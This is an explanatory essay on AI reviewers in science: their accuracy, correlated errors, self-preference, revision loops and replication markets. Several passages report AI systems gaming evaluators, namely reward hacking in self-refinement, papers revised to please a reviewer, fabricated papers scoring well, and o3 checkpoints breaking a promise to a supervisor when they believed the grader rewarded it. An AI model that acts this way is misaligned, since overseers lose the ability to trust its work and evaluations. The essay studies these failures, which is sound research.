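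Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had inserted into published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of the significance errors, but the system dropped some of its findings when merging several reviews into one. No human reviewers took this test, so it can't show whether people would have found more.

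ICLR 2025 used AI to improve human reviews instead of writing new ones. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that read a review and suggested how to make vague comments more specific, resolve misunderstandings and remove rude remarks. The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for feedback and used the rest as a control group. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and no one else on the paper's committee saw them.

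Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version came first preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but Thakkar and colleagues had picked these cases from reviews that incorporated most of the suggestions. The agent mostly asked for more detail. It seldom pointed out misunderstandings because it was allowed to only when it could quote a passage proving the reviewer wrong.

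The feedback did not significantly change how many papers the conference accepted. The conference could still have chosen better papers, but the trial had no independent measure of quality to test that. The trial does show that AI feedback can make reviews clearer. In 2026, ICML, another leading machine learning conference, offered authors AI feedback before they submitted their papers.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author and used AI reviewers to decide which papers human experts would review (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed all 253 complete submissions. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then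 used both kinds of review to select 48 papers.

The three reviewers had the same instructions, which Bianchi and colleagues had adjusted so that the scores would match human scores on earlier ICLR papers, yet they applied very different standards. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 4.2. On the papers that an expert also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the expert suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results.

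Human experts reviewed only the papers that passed the AI review, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. A program also searched the web for every reference in the submissions and found at least one suspicious reference in more than half of the papers. This check is useful because a fabricated reference can look normal to a reviewer that reads only the text.

### Which criticisms are correct and useful

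Scores and surveys don't show whether a reviewer's individual criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the natural and health sciences. Most of the papers had appeared in *Nature Communications*, which publishes its reviews. The scientists assessed whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The AI reviewers could read the paper's supplementary files, run code and search the web.

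| | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Best human reviewer of each paper** | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| **Worst human reviewer of each paper** | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| **Gemini 3.0 Pro** | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. GPT-5.2 scored clearly higher than the best human on the combined measure, and the other two models' scores were not significantly different from that reviewer's. The scientists judging the reviews often disagreed about importance. When two of them assessed the same case, they gave the same rating only 60% of the time.

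The percentages also don't reflect how many criticisms each reviewer made. The AI reviewers could make at most five per paper, while human reviewers had no limit. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 times to those by GPT-5.2. An author would therefore have learned more from the best human review, despite having to read more minor points. The five-criticism limit may explain much of this gap. When Kim and colleagues raised it to 15 in a later test with an AI judge, GPT-5.4 made about twice as many criticisms, and the share that met all three standards did not fall.

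About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms appeared in no human review of the same paper, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct, so AI reviewers can catch problems that a human panel misses. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points, so replacing the panel with them would lose more than half of its criticisms.

AI reviewers were especially good at laborious checks. The scientists most often praised them for their attention to statistics and for inspecting source code. Reviewing a physics paper about using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared the main formula with the algorithm and the code and noticed that they did not match. The expert who judged this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

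The most common weakness was ignorance of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, which would be a reasonable objection in many fields. The expert explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to release it. The criticism was therefore of little use in deciding whether to publish this paper. It was arguably still a fair criticism of the field, since a field's customs can be bad for science and Merton's principle of organised scepticism applies to them too.

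Other errors came from poor reading. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the difficulty of keeping track of long papers with many additional files. An author can refute such a criticism in a sentence, but The AI Scientist's reviewer decides without hearing from the author.

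Outright false criticisms are fairly rare in current systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several systems on astrophysics and machine learning papers without planted errors. For most systems, a panel judged fewer than 10% of the criticisms clearly false.

A more persistent problem is that automated reviewers make too many minor criticisms. In a comparison of reviews from ICLR 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words, while human reviews averaged 454. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that AI reviews of 20 computer architecture papers repeated most of the human reviewers' comments, especially the serious ones, but added between 4 and 54 others per paper. Neither the number of human comments the AI repeated nor the number it added was related to whether the paper was accepted. When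 no person makes the final decision, a system needs to judge which faults should prevent publication, which remains a separate skill from finding them.

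## What goes wrong when authors and reviewers are the same kind of model

In many AI scientist systems, the agent that writes a hypothesis or paper and the agents that review it run on the same language model, or on models with similar training. This causes two problems. Similar reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A system that keeps revising its work until a reviewer approves may also raise its review score more than it improves the science.

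### How many reviewers a panel is worth

Averaging several reviews helps because independent mistakes partly cancel out. It helps less when there is correlated error, the tendency of several judges to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose n reviewers are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

where σ² is the variance of a single reviewer's error. If the reviewers were independent, it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers who would be as reliable as the panel:

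effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers with r = 0.49 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.49), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding reviewers soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent reviewers cannot exceed 1/r.

| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 10 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| **0.2** | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
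| **0.49** | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| **0.77** | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI Scientist's five reviews all come from one model with one prompt, so their scores may well correlate more strongly with each other.

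However, 0.49 is a correlation between scores, and the formula uses the correlation between errors. Two reviewers who judged every paper perfectly would have perfectly correlated scores but no errors. To separate shared insight from shared error, suppose that each score is the sum of the paper's true quality, an error common to all reviewers and an error specific to that reviewer. If quality accounts for a share q of the variance in scores and the common error for a share s, the correlation between two reviewers' scores is q + s, but the correlation between their errors is s/(1 − q).

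If the whole 0.49 correlation comes from common error, five reviewers are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. If quality accounts for 0.25 and common error for 0.24, the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.32 and the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent reviewers. If the correlation comes entirely from quality, the panel is equivalent to five. The 1.7 is therefore the pessimistic end of a wide range. The low correlation with human scores suggests that the models agree partly about things human reviewers don't value, but human scores are so noisy that even a very good reviewer would match them poorly.

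The AI reviews also had similar text. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the similarity between lists, with a maximum of 1. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The AI reviewers also asked stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

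Using only two models and one prompt must have made the AI reviews more alike. At the conference itself, where reviewers presumably used various models and prompts, the gap was much smaller. Among all 75,800 reviews, those that a detection program classified as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across different papers, against 0.467 for the rest. This measure also reflects style, so reviews that score as similar may still contain different objections. But in the experiment with 60 papers, the gap between AI and human reviews grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions.

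AI reviews don't seem to make up for their similarity by being better. Human scores predicted ICLR's decisions more accurately than AI scores did, though this may be partly because area chairs discounted the AI reviews. Baumann and colleagues make a stronger argument by distinguishing distributed from centralised error. Human reviewers have different biases, so a paper that one treats unfairly may get a fair reading from another. If one model reviews every paper, its blind spots affect every decision.

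### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure the correlation of errors directly when they know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the second followed from the first. The reference answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the majority opinion of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 judges with independent errors.

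A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some questions are harder for everyone, but by Kohli's main estimate this explained only 7% of the shortfall. A few of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the reference answers were majority opinions.

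More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Some of the leading models' shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate judges appear to fail together.

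*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models more often give the same answer when both are wrong. It also found high agreement in unexpected pairs, including a model from Google and one from the company Writer with no publicly known connection, which gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

Voting can therefore discard correct answers that some models on a panel gave. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

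People already know the answers to these tests, unlike a new hypothesis about ALS. Forecasting is closer to judging a new hypothesis, because nobody knows the outcome yet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to 2.1. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from other research, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

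### Judges that favour their own kind

A shared mistake can also favour one side, as when a judge rates its own output above equally good work by others. This tendency, called self-preference, varies greatly between models. In one set of pairwise comparisons, *UDA* (2025) found that some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

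*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can still favor their own answers when they grade with checklists. When models graded medical answers against lists of criteria, Google's small Gemma-4B model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while models in Meta's Llama family showed no strong preference for themselves or each other. The bias was comparatively low on criteria that are easy to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions. A reviewer agent that checks whether a hypothesis names a measurable outcome may therefore be fairer than one that rates how promising the hypothesis is.

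A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses several ways to separate the two explanations, including using tasks whose answers can be verified. Differences in quality also confound studies of AI reviews of AI-written papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) examined papers and reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and found that papers written with AI most often received a score of 3, compared with 6 for human-written papers. If AI reviewers are lenient towards weak papers in general, they will seem to favour AI-written ones even without a preference for them.

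Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a fairer comparison in *LLM-REVal*. They collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write a paper from the keywords of each one. To save money, the models predicted their experimental results instead of running experiments. The researchers capped the claimed improvements at the level of the matching human paper. Three models then reviewed both sets of papers.

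| Reviewer | Human papers, mean score | AI papers, mean score | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers gave the AI papers higher scores. The DeepSeek reviewer favored them less than GPT-5.5 did, although DeepSeek models had written them. This suggests a preference for AI-written papers in general, which a designer could not avoid just by using a reviewer from another company.

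Human readers did not share the AI reviewers' preference for AI papers. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper by the largest margin and showed each pair to two people with graduate training in computer science, without revealing who had written which paper. These readers preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI paper in 33.3%. Choosing the most extreme pairs exaggerates the disagreement, and with only 30 judgments the readers' lean towards human papers could be chance.

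Self-preference could also affect hypothesis tournaments. Co-Scientist's own judge scored Google's 2025 test, so self-preference may explain some of the system's lead over the experts' guesses.

### Revising until the reviewer approves

A fixed bias does limited damage when a reviewer reads a paper once, but more when the author can revise the paper and resubmit it, because the author can then find out which changes get better reviews.

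Suppose an agent makes random changes to a paper and keeps each one that raises the reviewer's score. Some changes affect the quality of the research, and others affect only its appeal to that reviewer. The score doesn't separate the two, so the agent keeps both kinds, even without any intent to deceive. If quality and appeal vary independently and by equal amounts, on average half of the rise in the score will come from better research. If appeal varies twice as much, because rewording a claim is easier than running a better experiment, only a fifth will.

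The author also benefits from chance, because a language model may score the same paper differently each time. A paper with a 20% chance of passing one review has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent reviews. Human authors also write to please referees and resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, but they can rarely get a new verdict on every draft from the same referee within minutes.

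In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model both revised essays and scored them, while people rated the same essays by the same criteria. The paper defines reward hacking as a significant divergence between the two sets of scores. This is a useful test for any revision loop, but it requires human ratings, which automated review is supposed to make unnecessary.

Li and colleagues had a model revise rejected papers in response to the AI reviews and resubmit them, for up to six rounds. In the first round, the average score GPT-5.5 gave rose from 4.99 to 5.29 for human papers and from 5.37 to 5.80 for AI papers. Part of this increase may be statistical, because papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when reviewed again, even if unchanged.

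For 22 revised papers, the researchers listed the objections that appeared in the first reviews but not in the second. They set aside 56 that rewriting could not have resolved, such as requests for comparisons with other methods. Two annotators found that the revisions had resolved 81 of the other 174, or 47%. The remaining 93 objections had disappeared even though the problems were still there. Some probably disappeared by chance, since no review lists every fault. But a system that treats the absence of an objection as evidence that the problem was solved would count all 93 as progress.

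The loop can also influence which questions a system studies. Li and colleagues compared papers about the failures and risks of AI models with papers that proposed new methods and had equal human scores. The three AI reviewers scored the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Further revision didn't help much, and GPT-5.5's average score for a group of such papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75 over five revisions. A system that chose topics by these scores would learn to avoid looking for failures, which is close to the opposite of Merton's organised scepticism.

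*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) predicts a similar narrowing across science. Research that authors optimise for automated review may become defensive, answering familiar objections in advance and avoiding questions whose importance is hard to demonstrate. The paper does not measure this effect, but people have long made the same complaint about human grant panels.

Authors can deceive AI reviewers too easily. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after superficial rewriting. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI reviewers gave fabricated papers acceptance-level scores, sometimes while raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

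### Models that learn to please a grader

A model may have learned to please graders before anyone builds it into a research system. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that has learned to do the task well as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

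To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

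| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Later version** | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed whichever preference it attributed to the grader, so it was not simply less honest. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often, though the strength of the trend varied. Training that explicitly rewards cheating has a larger effect. In an open OpenAI model that researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

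None of these tasks involved writing papers, and safety training may weaken the tendency in released models. But Højmark and colleagues also count evaluators and monitors as graders, and a reviewer agent is an evaluator. If a research agent has this tendency, it could write for the reviewer from the first draft, even without a revision loop to teach it to. High review scores would not reveal the problem, because the agent would be writing to get them.

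### Using different models

The most common remedy is to choose reviewers from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this often helps less than designers expect. Suppose a system accepts a paper only if two reviewers both approve it. If they accept bad papers at rates p₁ and p₂, and these errors have a correlation of r, the share of bad papers that pass both is

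p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Making reviewers slightly more accurate can stop more bad papers than making their errors less correlated. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of bad papers, and a paper passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 4% of bad papers pass, but at a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and reducing each reviewer's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

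Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used 15 open models that judged whether simple statements were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.26 for different-family pairs and 0.36 for same-family pairs. But both models still accepted 8.9% of false statements in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. When the judgments were read another way, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

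Mixing strong and weak models reduces correlation more. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges, a measure of how much independent information a panel has, from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak judges can also add mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three.

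A designer can find out which panel works best by testing candidates on a small set of cases with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for cases without known answers. They ask two judges separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. After correction for a tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses errors when both judges consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. These errors are probably more dangerous for a research system, because they look like a well-founded consensus.

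### Keeping a reviewer outside the loop

Another remedy is to use one reviewer to guide revisions and a second, which had no part in them, to evaluate the result. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system built mainly at Google. The system starts from a published machine learning method, looks for a better one and writes a paper about it. A reviewer agent called ScholarPeer scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, one agent plans new experiments to answer the criticisms, another runs them, and a third revises the paper. The cycle repeats until the score reaches 8 or the system runs out of rounds. A meta-review agent can then send the whole idea back for improvement.

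Nam and colleagues also gave the papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system had not used during development. The results for 49 papers were as follows.

| | Accepted by ScholarPeer, inside the loop | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer, outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **First draft** | 23 (46.9%) | 24 (49.0%) |
| **After one round of revision** | 39 (79.6%) | 36 (73.5%) |
| **After two rounds** | 46 (93.9%) | 34 (69.4%) |

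Both reviewers approved more papers after the first round of revisions, which is evidence that the revisions did more than exploit ScholarPeer's quirks. They included new experiments, so they could have made the papers better. After the second round, ScholarPeer approved seven more papers, while the outside reviewer approved two fewer. The drop of two could be chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if the first round fixes most of the real faults and later rounds increasingly tailor the papers to what ScholarPeer favors.

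Even the first-round gain is smaller than the acceptance rates suggest. The outside reviewer's average rating rose only from 5.6 to 5.8, which means many papers must have been just below its acceptance threshold. The outside reviewer is also a language model, and if it favors the same features as ScholarPeer, a revision that adds those features will get better reviews from both even if the research hasn't improved.

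Human readers provide a more independent test. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human-written papers and rated them equal overall. They slightly preferred the human papers for sound methods and the AI papers for the range of experiments. This is good evidence that ScientistTwo can write competitive papers, but it doesn't show how much the review loop contributed, because the reviewers rated only the finished papers and not earlier drafts.

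### Checking integrity separately

A reviewer that reads only the manuscript can't tell whether the code does what the paper describes. Nam and colleagues therefore added an audit that reruns the code to see whether it reproduces the reported scores, looks for violations of the task's rules, verifies that the references exist, and compares the method section with the code.

The reported scores were reproducible in every project, but the other checks found problems when the system ran without its repair agents. In 11 of 50 papers, the method description did not match the code. One project broke the rules, and 19 of 1,840 references failed verification. With all the repair agents on, the remaining 49 papers passed every check.

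The repair agents work on the same things that the audit measures, so they are also revising until a check passes. This is less risky when the check is hard to pass without fixing the fault, such as checking whether a reference exists or whether a program produces the reported number. Comparing a method section with code requires more judgment, and a model that misreads the code may make the same mistake when repairing the paper and when auditing it.

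Such checks are still needed when review scores are high. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives its own system the highest average rating of six AI scientist systems, 5.75 against 4.50 for the runner-up, but concludes that review scores alone are insufficient and that authors need to inspect the work and report its hallucinations. An integrity audit can do some of that inspection, but a paper can pass all four of ScientistTwo's checks and still test its idea on the wrong data or address an unimportant question.

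## Prediction markets for replication as a precedent

A reviewer agent seldom finds out whether its verdict on a paper was right. Human referees seldom do either, because repeating every published study would cost too much. Since 2012, social scientists have tried replication markets as a partial remedy. Researchers bet on whether a published finding will replicate, and a replication with new data then determines who gets paid.

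The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed betting on research results as a way to reach scientific consensus faster and to correct beliefs that are popular but wrong, as Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020) recount in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*

### From a published claim to a payout

The organisers first pick a claim from a paper. For example, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinates replications, included the claim that people who perceive more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The original experiment had a p-value of 0.006, meaning that if goal conflict made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong 0.6% of the time.

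A team then plans a replication with new participants, usually more than in the original study. The team states in advance what will count as success, normally an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05.

The traders, who are mostly academics, read the original paper and the replication plan and receive tokens to trade with. A contract on the claim pays one token if the claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the claim has a 70% chance of replicating can expect to profit on average by buying at any price below 0.70. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price moves towards a compromise between the traders' beliefs. After about two weeks the organisers close the market and take the final price as the group's estimate of the probability. After the replication, the contracts pay out and the organisers convert the tokens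 into money.

### How the scoring rule sets the price

On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller. A few dozen researchers trading on dozens of claims would often find nobody on the other side, so replication markets use an automated market maker, a program that will always trade at some price. It usually sets the price with the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought q1 contracts that pay out when the claim replicates and q2 that pay out when it doesn't, the rule computes

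C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

and a trade costs the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of a very small purchase of the first contract is the slope of C with respect to q1:

p = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b))

The constant b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. Suppose that b = 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.50. A trader who believes that the goal-conflict claim has a 70% chance of replicating buys until the price reaches 0.70. That requires

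q1 = 100 ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 85 contracts

at a cost of

100 ln(0.7/0.3 + 1) − 100 ln 2 ≈ 51 tokens

The average price is about 0.60 because each contract costs slightly more than the last. If the claim replicates, the trader receives 85 tokens, a profit of 34. If it fails, the trader loses all 51. With a 70% chance of replication, the expected gain is about 8 tokens.

The same trader would expect to earn less by stopping earlier or going further.

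| Price at which the trader stops | Contracts bought | Cost in tokens | Expected gain if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.60** | 41 | 22 | 6.1 |
| **0.70** | 85 | 51 | 8.2 |
| **0.80** | 139 | 92 | 5.4 |
| **0.90** | 220 | 161 | −7.1 |

A trader who cares only about the average gain and has enough tokens therefore does best by moving the price exactly to their own belief. Real traders may not have enough tokens. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, describes a market in which b was 100 and each trader had 100 tokens, worth $50, to spread over 41 claims. Spending ten tokens moved a price from 0.50 to about 0.55, so a large move usually took several traders who agreed.

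With b = 100, the market maker can lose at most 100 ln 2, or about 69 tokens, on each claim, however well the traders forecast. This loss is in effect a subsidy that the organisers pay for information. A hypothesis tournament has no comparable payout, because the judge's verdict is itself the result.

### How well human traders have done

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the forecasts from four projects that had tried to replicate 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. They treated a closing price of 0.50 or more as a prediction of success. By that standard, the markets correctly predicted the outcome for 75 findings, or 73%.

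| | Replicated | Did not replicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Closing price of 0.50 or more** | 47 | 25 |
| **Closing price below 0.50** | 3 | 28 |

Low prices predicted outcomes much more reliably than high ones. Of the findings priced below 0.50, 90% failed to replicate, while only 65% of those priced higher succeeded. The traders were too optimistic, since the average closing price was 0.63 but only 49% of the findings replicated. Some of their apparent errors may be cases where the replication missed a real effect, because the samples in two of the projects were large enough to detect effects of the size originally reported but could easily have missed smaller ones.

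The markets predicted replication only slightly better than a survey the same researchers had filled in before trading began. The average survey answer was correct for about 66% of the findings, seven percentage points below the markets. That gap could be due to chance, although market prices were closer to the outcomes on average.

A rule that needs no experts would have been right about 73% of the time in the pooled data, the same as the markets. The rule predicts that an original finding will replicate if its p-value is below 0.005 and won't otherwise. Findings below that threshold replicated 74% of the time, and those above it 28% of the time. The market prices were still more informative, with a correlation with the outcomes of 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the threshold. But the traders could see the p-values, which may explain much of their accuracy.

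A newer test by Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, gave weaker results on classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. The prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. The markets and the survey were each right about 18 of the 28 (64%), while predicting success every time would have been right about 16. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets can supplement replications but are a poor substitute for them, which seems right for both sets of results.

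### SCORE

The largest test of replication forecasts was SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Experts were to forecast whether about 3,000 claims from social and behavioural science would replicate, covering about 300 a month, and other researchers were to test about 5% of the claims by replication. If the forecasts proved accurate for the tested claims, people could put some trust in the forecasts for the rest.

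The main results appeared in April 2026 in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues. It reports replications of 164 papers, of which 49% succeeded by the usual criterion. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares forecasts collected by two teams with the outcomes of 37 high-powered replications. One team ran surveys and prediction markets. The other, the repliCATS project, used structured groups, in which people discussed a claim and a formula then combined their individual estimates. Across several methods of turning the raw answers into a forecast, the median accuracy was 73% for the market team and 68% for the groups. The best method reached 76% for the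 market team and 78% for the groups. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives these last two figures the other way round, but the difference between them amounts to only one of the 37 replications.

Both figures come from picking the best of several methods after seeing the outcomes, so the medians are probably a better guide to future accuracy. With so few replications, chance could also shift either figure by about 14 points. The results do show that the earlier markets' success was not limited to the findings they covered, but they give no clear reason to prefer trading to discussion.

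Before the forecasters saw any individual claims, the market team asked them what share of all SCORE claims would replicate. The average survey answer was 49% and the market price closed at 0.48, both almost exactly right, whereas forecasts for single findings in earlier markets had been too high. The forecasters may have remembered the rates from previous projects, which were also close to half. They were less accurate about how replicability varies. They expected a rise from 43% for papers published in 2009 and 2010 to 55% for those from 2017 and 2018, but Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year. They also expected 58% in economics, where the actual rate was below 50%.

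A market's accuracy depends on how its contracts define success, because a trader can be right under the contract's definition and wrong under another equally reasonable one. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to the SCORE replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Some definitions require the new effect to be about as large as the original one, and others require the two studies together to still support the claim.

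### Markets run by bots

Human traders are slow and need paying, so several teams have tried to replace them with software. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a market in which every trader is a small program, or bot. A separate program extracts 41 features from each paper and its records, including p-values, sample size, number of authors, citations and whether the work had outside funding. The bots use these features rather than reading the paper as a language model would.

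Each bot starts with a little cash and buys only one kind of contract, either "will replicate" or "will not replicate". It buys when a paper's features fall within a certain range and the price is acceptable. The logarithmic scoring rule sets the price, as in the human markets. During training, the bots trade on papers whose replication results are known. The system deletes bots that lose money and keeps profitable ones, copying them with small random changes and mixing their settings. After 50 rounds of this evolution, the surviving bots trade on papers that were not in the training set.

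The market scored only 68 of 192 papers (35%) from earlier replication projects, because its bots don't trade when a paper is too unlike those they trained on. It was right on 89% of those it scored. Using its scores where they existed and tossing a coin for the rest would have given the right answer about 64% of the time. Abstaining is still useful because it gives a rough warning that a forecast would be unreliable, a warning that the models Sehwag and colleagues tested could not give.

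Many of the features, such as the authors' average citation record and several measures of the journal's standing, describe a paper's reputation rather than its evidence. A bot that learns to trust well-known authors may forecast better, but it breaks Merton's norm of universalism. It would also help little inside an AI scientist system, where every hypothesis has the same author.

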